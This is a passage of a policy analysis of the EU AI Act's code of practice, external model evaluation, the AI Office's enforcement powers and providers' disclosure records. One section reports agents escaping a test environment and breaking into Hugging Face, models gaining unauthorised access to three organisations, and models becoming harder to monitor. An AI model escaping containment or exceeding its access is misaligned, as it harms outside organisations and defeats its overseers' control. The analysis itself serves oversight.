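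- computing power, staff and engineering help, for example to find software bugs that lower a score.

The appendix treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. The signatory may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission, but it may run background checks on anyone who could get access to unreleased weights. The word "appropriate" qualifies most of these entitlements, so a provider and an evaluator can disagree about whether a given test needs access to the model's activations.

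A company may go without external evaluators in two situations. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The second is when the company searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, promptly notified the evaluators it identified, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. In the second situation, it may still release the model, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

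A search of 20 business days followed by 20 days of testing takes eight weeks, not counting contract negotiations. A provider that opens its call four weeks before launch and finds a willing, qualified evaluator can't claim the exemption, because the search succeeded. It would have to delay the launch or argue that a shorter test was enough. The confidentiality agreement is the weak point because the provider drafts it. If the terms are so harsh that every good evaluator refuses them, the provider can report that it found nobody who qualified.

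Measure 7.4 gives the AI Office some means of spotting this, because a signatory that used no external evaluator has to justify that in the Model Report. A signatory that used one has to explain its choice against the qualification criteria. Evaluators control whether their findings are published, but the measure does not require them to write a report, and they cannot veto a release. If an evaluator concludes that a model is too dangerous to release, the provider can still release it and describe in the Model Report whether and how that advice influenced the decision.

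The cybersecurity duty is weaker. Appendix 4.5 calls for independent reviews of a company's security only "if internal expertise is inadequate". The company judges this itself, as it would have under Microsoft's proposal for model testing. The second draft's accreditation requirement is also gone.

### What outsiders may do after release

Some problems become apparent only once a model is in use. Under Measure 3.5, a signatory therefore gives an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to its most capable released version, to that version's chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. It can provide this access through an online interface, on its own hardware or premises, or by publishing the weights. It must publish its criteria for selecting applicants, which can be stricter for the version with the fewest mitigations.

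The measure also gives these evaluators legal protection, often called a safe harbour. The signatory may not sue them, cut off their access or otherwise retaliate for their tests or publications, as long as they meet five conditions. They must not:

- deliberately disrupt the service without permission;
- deliberately access or use people's confidential data in breach of EU law;
- deliberately endanger public safety;
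- use their findings as a threat;
- ignore the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure must not let the company delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless the case is exceptional, for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. So if a researcher tells a company on Monday 2 November 2026 that she can get past its safeguards against bioweapons advice, the company can normally hold back her paper until about mid-December. A company could fix many flaws in ten working days, but some require retraining the model, so the limit is a reasonable compromise.

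The measure describes evaluators whom the company has selected and given access, so an academic who tests the same model through an ordinary paid account can't be sure it protects her. Partnership on AI asked for "robust safe harbor provisions" and more detailed guidance on external evaluation in future versions of the code.

### A slightly weaker successor

Suppose a provider released Model A in November 2025 after a full risk assessment. External evaluators tested it for all four compulsory risks, and the AI Office received the Model Report. In October 2026 the provider releases Model B, which is smaller and cheaper and scores a few points lower on every relevant benchmark.

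Model A first has to qualify as a "safe reference model". It does, because it completed the assessment, the AI Office has its report, the provider knows its own model well, and nothing suggests that its risks are unacceptable. Under Appendix 2.2, Model B then counts as similarly safe or safer if the provider foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, if its scores on lightweight benchmarks are no higher than Model A's, and if no known difference in its design or safeguards would materially raise the risk. The provider concludes that B meets all three conditions, with these results:

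| Check | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluation before release | required | not required |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | required | not required |
| Published summary of the Model Report | required where needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk | not required |
| Updated Model Report every six months | required while A is among the provider's most capable models | not required |
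| Provider's own evaluations | required | required, but it can reuse earlier work that still applies |
| Model Report to the AI Office | required | required, with a justification of the exemption |
| Serious incident reports | required | required |

The exemption removes every check by an independent outsider, along with the summary that other researchers could have read. It leaves the provider's own evidence and the AI Office's power to question that evidence. The provider also decides whether the exemption applies, using benchmarks it ran itself.

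There is a good reason for the exemption, since evaluators are scarce and retesting a weaker version of a familiar model leaves them less time to test a new and stronger one. ALLAI nevertheless objects that models with similar architectures can pose different risks depending on how, where and by whom they are used. If Model B costs a tenth as much as Model A, far more people may use it to run scams, even though each answer is slightly worse. Elsewhere in the chapter, Samwald and colleagues list the number of users as a source of systemic risk, so a careful provider would take it into account, but a careless one would compare only the benchmark scores.

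The exemption applies to each risk separately, so if Model B scored clearly higher than Model A on cyberattacks, the provider would need external evaluators for that risk but could still skip them for the other three. If the provider released Model B's weights for download after keeping Model A's private, users could remove the safeguards, and the provider would struggle to argue that the risk had not grown.

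The date of the reference model matters more, because a model that was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the code's assessment. If Model A dated from May 2025, the provider could exempt Model B by comparing it with Model A, even if no outsider had tested either. Model B could then become the reference for Model C, because it has completed its own assessment. Appendix 2 also lets providers disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk. Ten successive releases that each gained half a point would add up to five points, but the appendix does not require the provider to compare the tenth with the original.

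If Model A later turned out to be dangerous, it would lose its status as a reference model. The provider would then have six months to find another or put Model B through everything it had skipped. People could keep using Model B in the meantime.

### Who would pay and accredit the evaluators

The final code lets the provider choose the evaluator, and the provider supplies the computing power and engineering support for the tests. Samwald and colleagues don't say who pays the evaluator's fee or what share of its income can come from one client before it becomes financially dependent. An evaluator that earns 60% of its revenue from a single developer would struggle to call itself independent, but the answer is much less clear at 15%.

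The Digital Services Act has more specific rules on auditor independence. Platforms pay for their own annual audits, but an auditor may not work for the same platform for more than ten years in a row, accept a fee that depends on the result, or have sold related services to the platform in the previous year. These rules limit a platform's influence over the auditor it pays. The AI Office could adopt similar rules in guidance without waiting for a new code.

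Soder and Oueslati propose that the AI Office accredit evaluators and supervise them for competence, independence and integrity. The AI Office, rather than the provider, would then decide who is qualified. If it also set standard confidentiality terms, providers could no longer avoid external evaluation by offering agreements that evaluators can't accept. But good accreditation criteria are difficult to write while evaluation methods are still changing, and slow approvals could shrink an already small pool of evaluators.

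Soder and Oueslati's proposal also relies on public money. The AI Office and the member states would fund new evaluators through grants and competitions, and governments would build up their own testing bodies, modelled on the UK's AI Security Institute and France's National Institute for the Security of AI. State evaluators don't need contracts from developers, but they do depend on them for access before release, and a government courting AI investment has a competing interest. Soder and Oueslati expect a firm legal requirement to create the market, because nobody will start an evaluation company if its clients can decide each year whether they want an evaluator. The argument is plausible and is the best answer to the complaint that there are too few evaluators.

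### Pledges and laws in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment, as the news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. An evaluator working inside the company could see far more than one who gets a month with a finished model, but either company could withdraw its promise.

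On 29 September the White House announced an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Meta, which declined to sign the European code, has thus accepted an outside auditor under the accord. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Illinois lawmakers have taken up outside scrutiny in a bill, SB 315. Unlike the pledges and the accord, legislation binds every company it covers once in force, including those that made no commitments.

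Article 55 of the AI Act does not specify who must do the testing, so only signatories to the code of practice have committed to using external evaluators. A signatory that ignores this commitment can no longer rely on the code to show that it complies with Article 55. Meta, which has not signed the code, may try to satisfy the AI Office with internal tests alone.

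## What the law accepts as evidence, and how the AI Office can check it

The AI Office will have to decide whether internal tests are enough for a company such as Meta, and it can do more than read the company's account of those tests. Some people want checking providers' evidence to be one of its main tasks. In November 2026, three non-profits (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell sent an open letter to EU leaders. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, compute use and evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

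Unlike a provider or a hired evaluator, a regulator has no launch date to meet or client to keep, and it can have a company fined for refusing to hand over a document. But the AI Office is small and exposed to political pressure. Pisonero Hernández reported for the news agency Agence Europe that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office also mostly supervises American companies. According to The Next Web, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026. A large fine on an American AI developer could bring a similar threat.

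### The powers

The AI Office's basic tool is the request for information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation it drew up under Articles 53 and 55, or for any additional information needed to assess compliance. The additional information matters more for checking because it can include the records behind a provider's claims, such as the job logs and cloud invoices behind the compute figure in the Model Documentation Form. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may write the reply, but the provider remains fully responsible for it.

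Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board. According to the text that Better Regulation reproduces, it may do so if the information it gathered under Article 91 isn't enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks at Union level. So if the AI Office merely doubts that a provider's documentation is complete, it must request information before it can test the model, but if it suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model without that step. The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the evaluation on its behalf.

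If the AI Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to order the provider to comply or reduce the risk, and in the most extreme case to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission may then make binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour without admitting an infringement.

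The European Commission's *Article 101* sets out the fines that back these powers. The maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the same maximum for every offence listed, including failure to answer an information request. A company that refuses to disclose its compute figure therefore risks as large a fine as one that breaks the underlying rule. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for ignoring an information request or blocking an evaluation, but the Act does not contain one for model providers.

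### How the AI Office learns where to look

With about 40 people working on safety, the AI Office can't examine every figure, so it relies heavily on others to alert it. The scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information for it, if it justifies the request. The panel had only just held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

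Downstream providers may lodge a complaint under Article 89(2). Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the company shows it builds on the model, makes a reasoned case and attaches evidence where it can. It has to give its name, which may put off a small company that can't easily switch to another model. Downstream providers have no right to see compute or energy figures, so they are badly placed to spot false ones. Their complaints are more likely to concern missing information about what a model can and cannot do.

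People who work with a provider can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool. Help Net Security lists engineers and contractors among the tool's intended users. An engineer who ran the training jobs could know that the reported compute figure is wrong, and would probably be a better source on that figure than any outside estimate.

Independent researchers have no formal channel for submitting evidence to the AI Office. Its general complaints tool does not cover model providers' duties, and the downstream channel is open only to companies that build on the model. If a university group estimates a model's compute at ten times the provider's figure, it can publish the estimate or send it to the AI Office or a member of the scientific panel, but nobody has to respond. The AI Office can therefore consider outside evidence, but that evidence has no formal standing. The Office could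 correct this at little cost by opening a form for researchers.

### What the Commission can demand during an evaluation

A provider could undermine an evaluation by offering a slow or filtered version of its model. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, in force since 10 August 2026, sets detailed rules to prevent this. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission specifies in a decision which technical means and components it wants and by when. It can also set minimum speeds so that a provider can't delay an evaluation by answering queries slowly.

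The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. It may include:

- an online interface or the provider's internal access;
- the source code and the model's weights;
- the infrastructure on which the provider hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using the model.

The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's own staff have, and for more if necessary. This is wider than the access external evaluators get under the code of practice, where the provider first judges what is appropriate. The Commission decides for itself what access it needs, although a provider could challenge its decision in court.

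The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging of the Commission's access where this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the test questions might train the model to answer them well, or work out which risk the Commission is investigating. The code already forbids signatories to store external evaluators' inputs without permission, but their systems could still record them. Checking that the logging is off remains difficult, though access to the hosting infrastructure would help because the Commission's experts could inspect it themselves.

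An evaluation of a model can't answer every question about how its provider built it. The list of possible access includes the infrastructure that hosts the model but does not mention the cluster that trained it. For several items on the documentation form, the AI Office would therefore have to combine an evaluation under Article 92 with a request under Article 91:

| Fact | What access to the model can show | What the AI Office would need to request |
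|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | the exact count | nothing more |
| Dangerous capabilities | results of its own tests | the provider's results, for comparison |
| Training compute | very little | job logs, chip counts, cloud invoices |
| Training energy | very little | meter readings or electricity bills |
| Training data | hints, such as text the model can recite | crawler logs, licences, dataset lists |

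For compute, energy and data, the AI Office still depends on documents held by the provider. These are harder to falsify than a single number, because another company usually has a copy of the invoices and electricity bills. But Article 91 covers only requests to the provider, so it does not entitle the AI Office to ask the cloud company for its copy. A legal briefing on Mondaq describes inspections of premises and interviews only for AI systems, where a different article applies. A financial auditor can ask a client's bank to confirm a balance, and the AI Office would benefit from a similar right.

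### Who may evaluate on the Commission's behalf

The Commission finds experts mainly through open calls, and it can build a standing list and later pick people from it without a new procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire experts under the EU's ordinary procurement rules.

To judge an expert's independence, the Commission looks at whether the expert shares owners, management, staff or resources with a provider. It also considers earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider during at least the twelve months before the evaluation. Experts declare their interests, stay independent throughout the appointment and keep what they learn confidential. The Commission assesses whether their information security is adequate before appointing them. Providers can object to an expert, giving reasons, but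 they can't veto the appointment.

If a provider hired an evaluator under the code in June 2026, the twelve-month period would usually require the Commission to weigh that contract before appointing the same evaluator in February 2027. The regulation does not make such contracts an automatic bar. A strict reading would exclude most of the firms with experience testing the most advanced models, while a loose reading might allow a provider's paid tester to check work that the tester had already approved. A sensible middle course would be to accept evaluators who have worked for other providers and reject those who have worked for the provider being evaluated.

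Some outside evidence may also reach the provider's side. If the Commission sends a provider preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, the provider gets at least 21 days to respond and can ask to see the file. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the provider can normally read the documents without redactions, but they may not pass the contents to the provider. Anyone who volunteers documents for the proceedings accepts that this can happen, so a testing organisation that hands over its secret question set takes a small risk that the questions will leak. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosure would harm its owner more than it would help the provider's defence.

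In urgent cases, the regulation also lets the Commission impose interim measures, including stopping a release, based on prima facie evidence, meaning evidence strong enough to suggest a breach before anyone has proved it. The Commission can also reopen a case if it closed the case based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. An outside finding that contradicts a provider's earlier answers could therefore lead it to reopen an investigation.

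### From dialogue to the first formal requests

Before August 2026, the AI Office relied on what providers were willing to tell it. According to the European Commission, the Office had been receiving information and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers of the most advanced models since August 2025. These are informal talks about how a company assesses and limits risks. The Commission calls them its first tool of choice and expected them to intensify after enforcement began. It reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

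This approach had mixed results. Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that in March 2026 an AI Office official complained that larger providers hesitated to share information, including the compulsory summary of training data, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming. The Next Web reported that Anthropic agreed in June to share its Mythos model after the EU had sought access for months. The formal powers had not yet begun, but they were only weeks away, which may have helped.

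A dialogue also produces weaker evidence than a formal request, even if the company gives the same answer in both. Both answers are self-reports, but the fine for incorrect or misleading information most naturally applies to replies to formal requests under Article 91, so the company and its lawyers have more reason to check those replies carefully.

The first formal requests followed in August 2026, and the Mondaq briefing divides them into two sets. In the set on safety and security, the AI Office asked how providers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, use independent external evaluators, and monitor models once people are using them. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that it left out some providers because it had already held close dialogue with them. Henna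 Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, later described the recipients as all the main AI companies, so the omissions may have been few.

The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed training-content summary nor taken part in the informal dialogues. The AI Office asked them to explain how they comply with EU copyright law and to provide the missing summaries, partly to help copyright holders find out whether a company had trained on their work. The AI Office needs no technical skill to use its power this way, since anyone can see whether a company has published a summary, but it is harder to tell whether a published summary is accurate.

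The requests almost certainly went out on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents providers of general-purpose models in the EU. The Mondaq briefing gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already quoted a Commission spokesman on the requests on 26 August.

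### Whether a "simple" request is binding

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In other areas of EU law, this phrase usually means that a company may decline to answer but can be fined if it answers and misleads the Commission. The AI Act has the same arrangement for some AI systems that the AI Office supervises. According to the Mondaq briefing, Article 75 lets the AI Office send either a simple request, which a company may ignore, or a formal decision, which it must answer.

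Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction. Under Article 91(5), the provider "shall supply the information requested", and under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply. A Sidley Austin lawyer quoted in The Next Web likewise says that refusing an information request is enough on its own for a fine. A letter's title can't change what the Act requires, so a provider that received one of the August requests under Article 91 had to answer it. A company might still argue in court that the word "simple" misled it, which could reduce a fine. The AI Office should drop the word from future letters to model providers.

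### What happened between October and December

By early November every company had replied and the AI Office was analysing the answers, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in Lisbon. The Commission had meanwhile turned its attention to incidents from the summer. OpenAI agents had escaped their closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic had disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

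On 14 October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to both companies because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews may have been describing the earlier letters, because the topics Virkkunen listed at the time (security, external evaluation and monitoring) were the same as in August. In Lisbon, she was more specific, saying that the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic the previous Friday, which was 6 November according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

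The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which affected Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed as a result. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that newer models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Virkkunen explained that the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. This weakens the argument that the provider knows its model best. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and the victim of a break-in or a journalist may then know more than the developer. Here outside evidence supplemented the companies' reports by showing the Commission which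 questions to ask.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its anonymous sources dated the questions about the incidents to October. A Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would be quick by the standards of the Digital Services Act. Christoph recalls that the Commission began its first cases under that law within months but imposed no fines in the first year.

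The cases could fail if the Act does not cover these incidents, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether it does. The Act exempts research activities, and the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. A provider whose model is already on the market has a continuing duty to assess its risks, so this argument looks stronger for released models than for models still in development.

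### Whether outside evidence can fulfil the provider's duty

Without a harmonised standard, Article 53(4) leaves providers two ways to demonstrate compliance. Most large developers rely on the code of practice. Signing it creates no presumption of compliance, but the Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may count adherence in their favour when it sets a fine. According to Christoph, non-signatories can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail.

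The other way is to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The phrase describes how a provider proves that it has met its duties, and the duties stay the same. A non-signatory can use its own template instead of the code's form, or submit an auditor's opinion along with its documents. But it still has to draw up documentation that contains everything in Annex XI, and can't offer someone else's evidence in its place.

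Article 53 doesn't require the provider's own employees to do the work. A provider could hire an engineering firm to measure the energy used in a training run and put the result in its documentation, but the provider would be responsible for any mistake in it. An outside measurement can therefore fulfil part of the duty if the provider adopts it, but an estimate published on a research group's website doesn't do so on its own.

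The Act is more open to outsiders in testing. Section 2 of Annex XI calls for providers of models with systemic risk to describe their "internal and/or external adversarial testing", in line with Recital 114. On this wording, a provider that hasn't signed the code could have an outside firm do all of its adversarial testing, or none of it. A signatory has less freedom to do without outside tests, and it can't outsource all of its testing, because under the code external evaluators work in addition to the company's own team.

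The Commission may not accept the second of these freedoms. Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that using external experts to test very capable models is an obligation under the AI Act. Article 55 doesn't support her, because it doesn't specify who must do the testing. She may have had the code in mind, or meant that the AI Office will treat external testing as part of any "adequate" alternative. Mätzler gives a similar impression when he writes that the AI Office expects providers to sign the code or comply with its three chapters another way. If so, the code would become the practical standard even for companies that rejected it. A company such as Meta could fairly object that this makes a voluntary code compulsory, and the EU courts might agree, though the company's case would be weaker if its internal tests were also poor.

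Measure 7.3(1)(g) is the part of the code that comes closest to letting an outsider fulfil a commitment. Evaluators can tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they received, and their account then replaces the provider's.

This exception is small but useful. Suppose an evaluator had a model for eight working days and never saw its chain of thought. The provider might describe this as "extensive pre-release access", while the evaluator would probably give the number of days. The AI Office could compare the evaluator's statement with the provider's answer to the August questions about external evaluators. Two separately written accounts of the same test are much better evidence than one. However, the signatory chooses whether to use this option, and a company that has restricted access has the least reason to do so. The measure also covers only access and resources, so the results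 still reach the AI Office through the signatory. The next version of the code could make direct statements from evaluators the default, with almost no burden on anyone.

### A provider that leaves its compute figure blank

Suppose a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion releases a closed model in September 2026. A respected research group estimates that training took 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations and says that the true figure could be three times higher or lower. The company leaves the compute field in its documentation blank and notes that a credible public estimate already exists.

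The documentation is incomplete from the day of release. Annex XI requires it to include the computational resources used for training, with no exception for facts that others have estimated. The gap also affects the energy figure if the company derives it from the compute. If the AI Office asks for the number under Article 91 and the company sends a link to the estimate, that answer is also incomplete. The largest possible fine is 3% of €2 billion, or €60 million.

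The estimate also can't settle whether the model is presumed to have systemic risk, which is what the AI Office most needs the figure for. The presumption in Article 51 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the estimate runs from about 0.7 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁵. Whether the company owes the AI Office a full Model Report depends on which side of that threshold the true figure falls.

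The company could try to close the gap by copying the estimate into the field, since the form accepts estimated values if the company describes the method. But if the company's own job logs show 4.1 × 10²⁵, then entering 2.0 × 10²⁵ means supplying information it knows to be wrong. The copied figure would be defensible only if the logs no longer existed, and even then the company could probably make a better estimate from the number of chips it used.

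A provider that refuses to sign the code must still document the compute, though not to two significant figures, since that precision comes from the form. It cannot use "alternative means" to show that it recorded something it left out. An open-source provider doesn't have to produce this documentation if its model carries no systemic risk, so the outside estimate may be the only figure available. The AI Office could still ask for the true number to find out whether the exemption applies.

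The outside estimate is much more useful when the company does fill in the field. Suppose it reports 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold, and one million hardware days (the number of chips multiplied by the days they ran). One million days is 8.64 × 10¹⁰ seconds, so each chip would have averaged about 9 × 10¹³ operations per second. If the chips can manage at most 10¹⁵, they ran at 9% of capacity, which is very low for expensive hardware. At 35% of capacity, the total would be about 3 × 10²⁵, close to the outside estimate and well above the threshold.

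Neither calculation proves that the company lied. Its figure falls within the research group's range, and the chips may have stood idle for long periods. To fine the company for a false figure, the Commission would need better proof, because it must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the company would have at least 21 days to answer with its own records. But the two calculations give the AI Office a good reason to demand the job logs, and the Commission can fine the company just for refusing to provide them.

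## How complete and accurate providers' own disclosures have been

The largest developers want regulators to rely mainly on what providers write about their own models. Providers' past disclosures can be used to test that idea, provided the test separates omissions from inaccuracies. If a training run used 1,900 megawatt-hours of electricity, a provider that leaves the energy field blank has omitted the figure, and one that enters 900 has reported it inaccurately. Very vague answers, such as "less than one million", count as omissions because they are true but leave out nearly everything a reader wants to know.

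Nearly all the research on providers' disclosures measures omissions, which anyone can spot by reading the document. Finding inaccuracies requires a second source, such as an electricity bill to check reported energy use, and outsiders seldom have one.

### What large developers disclose voluntarily

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published since 2023 by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the best-known survey of the large developers. Rishi Bommasani, one of its leaders, was also a vice-chair for the code's transparency chapter. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data, computing power and labour; 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and release; and 36 cover its use and effects.

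Seven companies wrote their own reports for the Index. For the other six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), the Index team searched public documents. An AI agent ran a parallel search, and the team checked what it found. Two people scored every indicator separately. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion.

Each company then received its draft scores and could contest them. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on 18.9 indicators, which raised their scores by 9.7 points. The final average was 40.69 out of 100, so it must have been about 31 before they replied. Companies evidently disclose more when asked specific questions, which is encouraging for the AI Office.

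IBM scored 95, the highest score in the Index's history, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14. IBM met all 34 indicators on resources, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each met three at most, and Midjourney and Mistral met none. Wan and colleagues conclude from this spread that secrecy is largely a company's choice, since companies in the same market scored at both extremes. This is partly persuasive, but IBM sells mainly to businesses and trains fairly small models. It estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, so it gives away less by publishing its compute than a developer spending a hundred times as much.

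Companies disclosed least about the topics covered by the numerical fields of the Model Documentation Form. The average company met 15% of the indicators on the properties of its training data and 26% of those on compute. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute and energy used in the final training run. Ten companies disclosed none of the key facts about environmental impact. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM supplied the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data.

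The trend across the editions is harder to read than the averages suggest:

| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | public documents | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | reports by the companies | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | seven company reports, six compiled by the team | 40.69 | 95 |

The 2025 edition kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55 new ones. Several of the adapted and new indicators are deliberately stricter, so a company could disclose as much as in 2024 and still lose points. Mistral, whose score fell by 37 points, wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. The fall in the average score is therefore weak evidence that companies have become more secretive. Scores were low in all three editions, however, which is strong evidence that companies disclose little.

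The scores also do not measure compliance with the Act. Companies chose their flagship models as of May 2025, so every model in the Index was on the market before the documentation duties began in August.

Signing the code has made little difference to what companies publish. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scores the documentation of 39 models. Models from signatories average 27.6 and the others 26.3. On compute and energy, signatories' models score 5.6% and the others 16.7%, probably because more of the others are open-weight. The code only encourages signatories to publish these figures.

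### How many training-content summaries exist

The training-content summary is a better test of compliance, because every provider must publish one. Few did so in the first months. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) found no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's 3-series. OpenAI and Google gave only brief descriptions in their model cards.

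Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026. They found four, for models from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-model company Bria AI. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also graded a "data summary" that Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model, because its structure resembled the official template.

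Two of the three researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has kept counting:

| Date | Summaries found | Models judged to lack one | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 | 66% |
| early December 2026 | 80 | 46 | 63% |

The August row comes from AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and the December row from its *GPAI Training Transparency*. Enforcement seems to have led more developers to publish summaries. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary that the Lab could find. By December, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had also published summaries, after the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies. But the share of models with a summary did not rise, because the Lab also identified many more models that it thinks need one.

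Neither column is exact. Microsoft accounts for 20 of the 80 summaries, including some for 2023 models such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, which do not need one until August 2027. The Lab's list of missing summaries includes Writer's Palmyra X5, whose summary probably isn't due until 2027 either, because the model was already Writer's flagship in May 2025. The list omits Alibaba, although the Lab had named it in August as a developer without a summary.

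Some of the 46 gaps depend on what counts as a separate model. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the Lab found none for GPT-5.6 Sol. One summary might cover both if OpenAI built Sol by modifying Luna, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it did. Google publishes one document for a family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral publish separate ones. The Lab found that models within a family often differ in important ways.

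The Lab could find no summary for four of IBM's Granite models, even though IBM has the best score in the Transparency Index. A company can evidently answer a researcher's questions about its data in detail without having published the summary the law requires.

### How good the summaries are

Blankvoort and colleagues divided the template into 242 checks, for example whether the provider gives a contact address. An evaluator scored each check 1, 0.5 or 0 and weighted it by importance, and a colleague then reviewed the scores. The results combine into a transparency grade, which covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and a usefulness grade, which covers how easily people can find, understand and act on the information.

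In the January group, the Swiss Apertus models scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The document for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness. Microsoft answered a question about public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information, which doesn't address the question.

By December the Lab had graded 64 summaries. Grouped by letter, its published grades come out as follows:

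| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | 6 | 7 |
| B+ or B | 9 | 4 |
| C+ or C | 46 | 26 |
| D+ or lower | 3 | 27 |

Small European developers such as Pleias and OpenLLM France hold most of the top places. Every graded summary from OpenAI and Anthropic received a D+ for usefulness, including the one for GPT-6 Astra. Meta, which rejected the code, received the same C and D+ as Anthropic did for most of its models.

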